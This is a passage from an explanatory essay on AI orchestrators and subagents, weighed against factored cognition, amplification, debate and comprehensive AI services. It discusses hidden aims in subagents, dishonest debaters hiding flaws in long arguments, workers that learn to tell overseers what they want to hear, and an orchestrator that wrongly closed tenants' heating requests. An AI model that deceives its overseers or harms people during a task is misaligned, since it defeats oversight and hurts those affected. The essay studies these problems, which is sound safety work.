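Activity logs would record what each identified agent did, and Zhang proposes the orchestration trace as a common unit for such audits. Identifiers and logs show who authorised an action, but a harmful result can consist entirely of authorised actions. In the housing case, every credential would have been valid. The company would be accountable as the owner, which is probably right, though Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one person can reliably oversee. If an owner can't realistically review 300 subagents, being accountable for them mainly means paying for the damage they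 cause.

Other researchers try to divide responsibility numerically. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) learns how much authority to transfer in a given situation, and includes a formal method for dividing responsibility for errors among the agents in a delegation chain. This could help a developer decide which agent to fix. It is less useful for liability, because the shares are assigned to software, and in the housing case no subagent made an error.

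### Who answers for an agent's agent

Under the common law of agency, an agent who appoints a subagent is generally responsible to the client for what the subagent does. If the housing company had hired a human property manager, who then hired a clerk to close the requests, the company could hold the manager responsible for the clerk's actions. The tenants could bring a claim against the company without working out whether the manager or the clerk had misread their silence.

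The main objection to applying this rule to AI is that the orchestrator isn't a legal person. It has no money and nobody can sue it, so it can't bear liability as a manager would. The company and the model's developer are the natural candidates to bear it instead, but each can blame the other, because the developer never saw the company's request or the list headed "no longer needed", and the company didn't train the orchestrator and had no way to check how it tends to behave.

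One reasonable approach is to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. The company chose a target that could be met by closing requests, and it let the orchestrator close them without approval. If the case is a one-off, most of the responsibility seems to belong to the company. If the same model closes unanswered requests for many customers, the developer's share should grow, because only the developer can see the pattern and retrain the model.

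## Factored cognition compared with learned decomposition

Years before models learned to run their own subagents, some AI safety researchers hoped that splitting up tasks would make powerful AI easier to oversee. Their idea, factored cognition, is to divide a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to answer or check each one on its own. The nonprofit Ought set out to test whether "individual agents who don't know the big picture" could answer difficult questions together (Ought, 2018). A learned orchestrator also gives narrow jobs to agents that can't see the whole task, but its developer trained it for a different purpose.

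### A small question tree

One of Ought's practice questions was how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) splits this into the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. With some further splits and made-up figures, the tree might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many cells are in the frog? | 4 million | 2 and 3 |
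| 2. What is the frog's volume? | 32 mm³ | 4 and 5 |
| 3. What is the volume of one cell? | 0.000008 mm³ | 6 |
| 4. How long is the frog's body? | 8 mm | A reference book |
| 5. How wide and deep is it? | 2 mm each way | A reference book |
| 6. How wide is a cell? | 0.02 mm | A reference book |

Six people could answer these questions without meeting. Whoever checks the answer to question 1 only has to check a division.

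Errors can still grow as later steps use earlier answers. If the answer to question 6 were 0.04 mm, the cell's volume would be eight times as large and the final answer would fall to 500,000, even if every other step were correct.

### Amplification and HCH

Paul Christiano proposed a way to train AI systems with such trees, called iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop:

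1. A person, H, receives a question and writes subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model, X, answer the subquestions.
3. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to predict H's answer directly from the question, and the loop starts again with the improved X.

At first the model X answers at random, so the human H does all the useful work. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and X then learns to answer those too. Splitting a question only has to produce a somewhat better answer than X would give on its own, even if the split is inefficient.

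The idealised version is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers questions with help from an exact simulation of themselves, which can consult another such simulation, and so on. Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, but did not know whether practical versions would be as capable as other AI systems or keep reflecting that judgement.

The safety argument rests on three premises:

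- Hard tasks split into pieces that people can check.
- No piece needs a long-range aim, and no piece has room to hide one.
- Combining sound pieces gives a sound whole.

Ought's design tried to make the premise about aims hold by isolating the pieces of work. Each person would have about 15 minutes, and only written questions and answers would pass between people, so no plan could develop unseen.

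Factored cognition is a form of process supervision, which judges the steps that lead to a result, while outcome supervision judges only the result. Ought places AI systems on a spectrum between the two and favours the process-based end. The difference matters most when results are hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a public transit plan, whose effects might take ten years to measure. Scoring the plan by how good it looks today would be faster, but would reward plans that only look good.

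In a comment on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, someone who had worked with Ought for a few months accepted the criticism that building a system out of human judgements doesn't ensure that it is aligned.

### People with ten minutes each

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a relay in late 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody had time to find.

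One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The players were inexperienced and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so this is weak evidence about what a practised group could do.

Ought also ran experiments in which people worked on separate branches of a tree. In 2019 it switched from splitting the work to splitting its evaluation, partly because interesting tasks needed enormous trees and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In one set-up, two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, read a music review and gave different answers to a question about it. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to pick the honest answer by asking further questions, and other judges evaluated the experts' replies in the same way. These trees also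 grew, and in an extreme case 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a decision.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used 49 shorter arguments about film reviews. Each judge saw one step, such as a claim and the quotations for and against it. The method accepted an argument only if every step seemed likely enough. It classified 69% of the arguments correctly, compared with 51% for rejecting them all. It accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and three other settings it reports classified between 55% and 67% correctly.

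Some steps were hard to judge in isolation because the evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. The full review showed that the activists were immature adults, but no short quotation did.

### Models that work on the pieces

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks. One asks where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle has been repeated many times. The question of where it is after 12 rounds can be split into where it is after six, and where an item starting there would be after six more. Amplification learned these tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However,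 a hand-written program split the questions, so the tests don't show whether people can split realistic tasks.

OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tried a more realistic task, summarising novels. A fixed program cut each novel into passages. A model from the GPT-3 family summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until it had covered the whole book. People wrote or compared summaries for individual steps without reading the book. Training scored each summary separately, so the quality of the final summary did not affect the scores of earlier ones. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

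The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than human-written ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than any of the individual steps, because errors accumulated up the tree. The model mistook a request for a character's hand in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance. A gradual build-up of resentment could vanish if each sign of it was too minor to include in a chapter summary. These results count against the premise about combining pieces, at least for fiction split in a fixed way. The tree did make some errors easier to trace, since a reader could follow a doubtful fact back to the original passage.

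Splitting can also make a model's written reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It either reasoned step by step, wrote subquestions and answered them in one context, or answered each subquestion in a fresh context:

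| Measure | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changed when the reasoning contained added mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

An answer that stays the same after someone corrupts the reasoning probably didn't depend much on that reasoning. Writing subquestions brought most of the improvement on this measure, even in one context. Separate contexts mattered more for reducing bias from sources such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, because the model answering a subquestion usually didn't see the suggestion. This somewhat supports the idea that isolation limits hidden influences, though it also lowered accuracy by about four points. However, the questions were short, and keeping a user's hint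 out of a subquestion is much easier than keeping out a tendency in the model's weights.

### A million steps without an error

The best result for splitting a task into very small pieces comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved a puzzle of over a million steps with a system called MAKER, in which each agent makes one move and sees only what it needs for that move.

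A single model call per move would almost certainly fail. With a 1% chance of error each time, it would make about 10,000 mistakes. MAKER therefore keeps asking for the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one likely wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right move is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99%, the formula gives these results for 20 disks:

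| Lead required (k) | Expected errors in the whole run | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote in the lead makes an error about 99 times less likely. Small models without extended reasoning were good enough for the task, whereas leading models in 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks when working alone.

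The votes have to be independent, and the right answer has to be the most likely one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time, requiring a four-vote lead lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 16%. MAKER discards badly formatted responses because they may come from confused reasoning. This reduces shared errors but can't rule them out.

MAKER shows that agents working on tiny, isolated steps can together complete a long task correctly. But Meyerson and colleagues designed the split by hand and leave open how a system could discover a good one. The puzzle is also unusually easy to split, because every step has the same form and the current position contains everything the next agent needs.

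### Flaws that nobody can find

A clear rule determines whether a move in the puzzle is right, but a long argument about economics or safety may contain a mistake that nobody can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. They were working on debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them, often by following the dispute down to a single step.

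Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and considers each step 99% likely to be right. If the possible errors are independent, the chance that all 100 steps hold is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

The conclusion is therefore probably unsupported, even though every step would pass inspection. A judge following Ought's rule, which is to reject an argument only if some step looks weak, would accept this argument. The judge also can't reject every long argument, because an honest answer to a hard question may need one.

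One reply is to let the honest side express doubt without pointing to a particular flaw. In prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, one model splits a claim into parts and another estimates the probability that each part is true. The first model can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The proof that the honest side can win assumes, roughly, that small changes in the estimates don't change the verdict. The 100-step argument violates this assumption, since raising every estimate from 99% to 100% raises the conclusion's probability from 37% to 100%.

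Another reply is to use steps that a computer can check with certainty. The 1,000 agents that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked this way. A proof checker accepts a lemma only if it follows, so no flaw in the steps goes undetected, however many there are. People still have to confirm that the theorem as written is the one they wanted, and most of the work companies give agents can't be stated as a theorem.

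### What changes when a model learns to split

Factored cognition and learned orchestration both divide tasks, but they supervise different things:

| | Factored cognition | Learned orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | A person, a fixed program, or a model that imitates a person | A model trained by reinforcement |
| Typical piece | A few minutes of human work or one model call | An agent run with many steps and tool calls |
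| What people judge | The pieces, or how they fit together | Usually the finished result, if anything |
| Purpose of the split | To make the work possible to supervise | To get better or faster results |

The reward for Kimi K2.5 has no term for how easily a person could check a subtask. The model's success at wide search shows that useful splits exist for some hard tasks, and some of the resulting subtasks happen to be easy to check, such as listing the three largest channels about home brewing. But an orchestrator could earn the same reward by assigning a subtask like "investigate the market and report back", whose result might take a person longer to check than to reproduce. Yuan and colleagues found that ordinary ways of splitting lowered scores on tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, so requiring small subtasks could also lower performance.

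If a person needed five minutes to compare each subagent's assignment, sources and report, checking a swarm of 300 subagents would take 25 hours.

The premise about long-range aims fits learned orchestration worst. An orchestrator's job is to pursue one goal across the whole run. A subagent that can take 100 steps and use tools also has much more room to form its own plan than a person with ten minutes. This doesn't show that Kimi's subagents have hidden aims, but their isolation is too loose to rule them out. Isolation also can't remove a tendency that all the copies share through their weights. In the discussion of the relay experiment, a commenter compared the hoped-for system to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job, so an outsider can understand it from the official paperwork. The commenter added that training doesn't produce this by default, because workers also learn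 to say what the boss wants to hear.

Combining the pieces can fail because orchestrators can lose requirements in handoffs. The housing company's subagents each did acceptable work, but the combined result left tenants without heating. A defender of factored cognition could fairly reply that nobody had checked the step that turned "did not answer" into "no longer needed". That step is also part of the work, and a person who saw the tenants' emails would probably have caught the mistake.

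Learned orchestration therefore doesn't refute factored cognition, because the systems in use aren't designed to meet its conditions. It does count against the hope that an AI system would be easy to supervise just because it has many parts. It also shows that commercial pressure can produce task-splitting without pieces that people can check. The results from Kimi and similar systems don't test whether a capable orchestrator could work with only checkable pieces, or how much performance it would lose by doing so.

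With amplification, people supervise the tree during training but don't get one to read afterwards. The trained X answers directly and may use a method quite unlike the person's split, and Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the split itself. Orchestration avoids this drawback because a swarm leaves a record of its assignments and reports in every run, although nobody trained it to make them easy to check.

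### Training for checkable pieces

Some training methods come close to rewarding a checkable split. Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to copy how people break up questions. The system answered about 30% of a set of complex web questions. On estimation questions like the one about the frog, its predicted splits matched the human ones only 15% of the time. Copying people should favour splits that people can follow, but it also limits the model to splits people would think of.

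Newer orchestrators get feedback on individual parts, but mostly for other reasons. Neither E³-ORCH's completeness reward nor Mosaic's session reward depends on whether a person can tell good work from bad.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained for checkable work more directly in 2024, though they studied a single model's written solutions, not subtasks divided among a team. They rewarded a strong model for solving school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could verify. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the solutions. Training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to check, which is a reason to suspect that the work of orchestrators trained on outcomes may also become harder to check.

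Researchers could run a similar experiment with an orchestrator by planting errors in some of the subagents' reports, giving a person ten minutes to check each assignment and report, and rewarding splits that help the person find the errors. They would also need to plant errors in how the orchestrator combines the reports. Otherwise, they could reward splits whose pieces are easy to check but add up to a wrong answer. People might not have to judge every piece, since Wu and colleagues' model learned to summarise whole books about as well from training on the first part of each book's tree of summarising tasks as from training on the whole tree.

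## Comprehensive AI services compared with learned orchestration

Factored cognition was a proposal for supervising AI, and Eric Drexler made a related proposal about what advanced AI would consist of. Many safety researchers at the time expected the main danger to come from a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent with long-range goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a large collection of limited services, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), could supply the same abilities, so nobody would need to build such an agent.

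### General ability from limited services

A service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a limited result on a limited budget in a limited time. His main example is a translation system, which could use deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology and still have no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given. Money or more computers wouldn't help it finish, and Drexler argued that developers who optimise for speed and low cost would select against systems that pursued them.

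Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones. In Drexler's sketch of an engineering service, one component discusses with the customer what to build, and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. Others generate, simulate and score designs. Developers can test each component separately and reuse it elsewhere. People still make the strategic decisions, because speed matters less for these and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

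Drexler didn't think this automatically made AI safe. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he saw "no bright line" between the services and such an agent.

In 2023, when large language models were already in wide use, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* restated the idea as a set of roles. To develop a drug, for example, several models would propose plans, most of which would be discarded. Other models would criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Agents would then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while separate monitors checked the results. Drexler specified that these are roles rather than systems, so one very capable model could fill all of them.

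One commenter argued that even if every agent were mostly aligned, they would face strong pressure to obtain larger budgets. Another replied that a deceptive agent would leave a record, and that people would stop using it once they discovered the deception. The second commenter also guessed that the extra checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware.

### Why critics expected agents to win

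Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticises tool AI, an older idea in which the system only gives answers and people act on them. Branwen's economic argument is that competitors will remove people who slow a system down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, people went from choosing the moves to choosing among the computer's suggestions. Later, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

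Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to try next. An agent can still answer without acting, so with enough training it should do at least as well as any tool.

CAIS is less exposed to this than tool AI, because a service may be an agent as long as its task is limited. Drexler also accepted that competition would lead people to hand fast, tactical decisions to machines. But the distinction between tactics and strategy is hard to apply to a swarm, where an orchestrator may make dozens of planning decisions in a run that lasts minutes. In some Claude Code settings, nobody has to approve the plan.

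Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) came out of several conversations with Drexler. Ngo found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectual jobs before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

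Ngo's example of a task that doesn't split well was writing the comments themselves. This required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and that impression kept changing as Ngo wrote. It wasn't clear how one service could hold the impression while another wrote the essay. Ngo also expected systems trained end to end, meaning as a whole on the final result, to outperform systems built from parts whose roles people had specified or could even understand. A service that combined all the others for arbitrary tasks would need broad knowledge and very long runs, which might make it the dangerous agent that CAIS was supposed to avoid.

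In a chapter on end-to-end training, Drexler asked what inputs and rewards could train one undifferentiated system to converse, drive and do AI research. A car trained only on roads would rarely see children chase balls, as they often do on playgrounds, so it would benefit from a separate model of how people behave. Drexler expected reinforcement learning to produce focused systems, including "managerial" ones. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinating service out of bounded services too, in which case their real disagreement was about how well such a system could compete.

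Learned orchestration provides evidence on four claims in this dispute: that services are specialised, that their scope is bounded, that planning is itself a bounded service, and that combining services adds little overhead.

### Specialists with the same weights

Drexler wrote in 2019 that it would be surprising if one network architecture were best at proposing Go moves, recognising faces and translating French. He found it "difficult to imagine" what a single general system could mean at the scale of all human knowledge. Large language models have gone a long way towards showing this. In Kimi K2.5's swarm, the "physics researcher" and the "fact checker" are the same model with different instructions, so one general model does both specialised jobs.

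An orchestrator can create a new service by writing a paragraph of instructions, which is much easier than Drexler had reason to expect. But Drexler's services were stable products that developers would test extensively before release, whereas nobody has tested a role that an orchestrator has just invented.

Drexler had evidence that specialisation can arise without being designed. In one translation network, a managing component learned to send fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which came to handle different features of language. This shows that dividing labour is useful, but the experts developed inside one jointly trained system and weren't built for known tasks. Ngo had warned against stretching the word "service" this far, because each lobe of the human brain would then count as a service.

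### Small models that direct larger ones

The closest thing to Drexler's picture is a small orchestrator that chooses among models from several developers. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained one at NVIDIA, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Orchestrator-8B can search the web, run code, or send a question to a mathematics model, a coding model or a general model such as GPT-5. It reads a description of each option, which another language model wrote after seeing how the option performed on ten sample tasks. It then alternates between reasoning and calling tools for up to 50 turns.

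Su and colleagues trained it with GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with a wrong answer gets a reward of zero. For a correct one, the reward combines correctness, cost, speed and the use of tools the user prefers, with weights that represent the user's priorities. The algorithm first rescales each quantity so that the worst attempt in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1:

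scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1 and low cost a weight of 0.5:

| Attempt | Answer | Cost | Scaled cost score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 10 cents | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| B | Right | 30 cents | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | Wrong | 5 cents | 1 | 0 |

Saving money therefore counts only if the answer is right. The term for preferred tools has a weakness because it rewards the number of calls to a tool, whether or not each call was useful, though the cost term discourages extra calls.

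The researchers also changed the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the orchestrator couldn't just memorise which model to call. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines; FRAMES, which tests factual research; and τ²-Bench, which tests the use of software functions. The cost and time are averages over HLE and FRAMES:

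| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents | 19.8 minutes |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents | 13.6 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B directing other models, without the training | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents | 18.3 minutes |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents | 8.2 minutes |

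Moonshot's results for Kimi K2.5 don't include a comparison like the one between the last two rows. With the same starting model and helpers, training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. This is good evidence that orchestration can be worth training, at least when the main decision is which model to ask.

Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 with basic tools is much smaller, at 2.0 to 2.5 points. On τ²-Bench, the lead depends on which GPT-5 score is used, because OpenAI had reported 84.2 and Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7. The cost saving is more convincing, since Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 in only about 40% of its steps on that benchmark.

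Su and colleagues then replaced the helper models with ones that Orchestrator-8B hadn't seen in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5. Orchestrator-8B still beat the six untrained orchestrators they tested, but its scores fell to 22.0 on HLE and 48.8 on τ²-Bench, and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. The other orchestrators also did badly with this pool, so weaker helpers probably explain part of the drop.

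Sakana AI's Conductor, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes out more of the plan, including the subtasks and which earlier results each worker will see. It can also choose itself as a worker, which lets it revise its plan after seeing the first results. Sakana trained it with reinforcement learning on changing pools of workers. It outscored every individual worker in its pool on LiveCodeBench (a programming test) and GPQA (advanced science questions). These scores don't show whether the team is better value, since a team makes several calls where a single worker might make one.

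Newer trained orchestrators such as E³-ORCH and DEORCH keep much of this design, including frozen workers and a penalty for cost.

Single general models have since improved quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE with tools, about twice the score of NVIDIA's 2025 system. A fair comparison would need a small orchestrator that can call models as strong as Fable 5.2, but the result suggests that a combination of the previous year's services can lose its advantage soon after a better general model is released.

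### Short lives and general abilities

Bounded lifetimes have held up better than any other part of CAIS. A typical subagent stops after one assignment or a fixed number of steps. Developers adopted these limits mainly to control cost and keep irrelevant material out of contexts, but the limits also leave a subagent little opportunity to pursue a long plan.

However, the limit applies only to a single run of a subagent. The subagent's work can remain after the run ends, as with the field guide that Cursor's agents kept. Any tendency in the weights the subagent shares with other copies can also remain.

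Scope is harder to bound than time. Drexler suggested restricting what a component knows, for example by training it on a narrow curriculum or compressing it into a smaller model. Most subagents are instead general models, limited by their instructions and the permissions in the harness. Broad knowledge doesn't by itself contradict CAIS, since Drexler's translator has it too. But an instruction is a weaker limit than missing knowledge, because a model can misread an instruction or fail to follow it.

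Drexler's argument that optimisation discourages wasted effort holds only if the developer penalises that effort. E³-ORCH's cost reward does this, but PARL's published reward does not. Such a penalty can also discourage careful checking.

### Is planning just another service?

Drexler listed selecting services, supplying them with resources and monitoring their quality as bounded tasks. Orchestrator-8B fits that description well. It plans for one question at a time, has at most 50 turns and loses reward for spending too much. It is also much less capable than some of the models it directs, which counts against Ngo's expectation that a coordinator would need superhuman planning ability and knowledge of the world. However, its tasks are short, and a small planner might fail at a longer one, such as rewriting a million lines of code.

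Longer projects, such as the rewrite of Bun, come closer to what Ngo had in mind. Their orchestrator has to keep track of the overall goal as individual subagents start and finish, so the broad planning ability is concentrated in the role that it was most important to keep bounded under CAIS. That doesn't by itself make the orchestrator dangerous, and these projects did have a defined end.

Using a small orchestrator doesn't avoid Ngo's dilemma either. Orchestrator-8B may be weak enough to test thoroughly, but it gets much of its ability from GPT-5, a general model that can itself plan and use tools, so someone still has to make GPT-5 safe.

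On end-to-end training, both sides were partly right. Training on final results beat prompting at combining models, as Ngo would have predicted. But the models came from different developers and remained separate, and the orchestrator had to communicate with them in human-readable language. Ngo had expected readable interfaces to be very uncompetitive, but they have turned out to be practical because the workers already understand ordinary language. If developers train orchestrators and workers together for long enough, the messages could become less readable, since the rewards described so far don't require clarity.

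### What it costs to combine services

Drexler proposed that a system could find the right service for a task by representing each task and service as a list of numbers, then choosing the services whose lists are most similar to the task's. An algorithm of the time could find 100 close matches among more than 10 million lists in milliseconds.

Finding a worker may be that easy, but choosing well is harder. When GPT-5 could delegate to other models, its HLE score fell from 35.1 to 21.2, largely because it kept choosing the weaker GPT-5-mini. Untrained Qwen3-8B instead relied heavily on GPT-5, which was expensive. Su and colleagues attribute GPT-5's choices to a bias towards related models. In a market of services, such a bias would favour the orchestrator's own developer, even if nobody intended it.

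After choosing a worker, the orchestrator has to explain the task, and requirements can get lost in the explanation. In Vals AI's tests, teams were much more expensive than single agents because they reread the same background. Orchestrator-8B still saved money because it could send many of its steps to cheaper models or tools. Combining services is therefore cheap for short, self-contained questions but often expensive for projects whose parts depend on one another.

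### Choices that developers did not make

Drexler offered CAIS both as a prediction of where AI was heading and as advice. His prediction underestimated how general individual models would become. His advice is harder to judge because developers have mostly not followed it.

The biggest omission in learned orchestration is the open agency model's separation of roles. Training has something like it, since a model makes several attempts and a separate grader scores them. After training, though, one policy usually makes most of the planning decisions. Plan Mode in Claude Code lets a person approve the plan, but not choose between plans from competing planners.

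Learned orchestration is compatible with comprehensive AI services. A developer could have three models each write a plan, then give those plans and the user's original request to an evaluator from another company. A person could then pick one plan, and the harness could give each subagent only the tools listed in it. The evaluator might catch a dropped requirement before 100 subagents acted on it. The added cost and delay may be worthwhile before a company changes all its customer records, but not before it looks up the weather in three cities.
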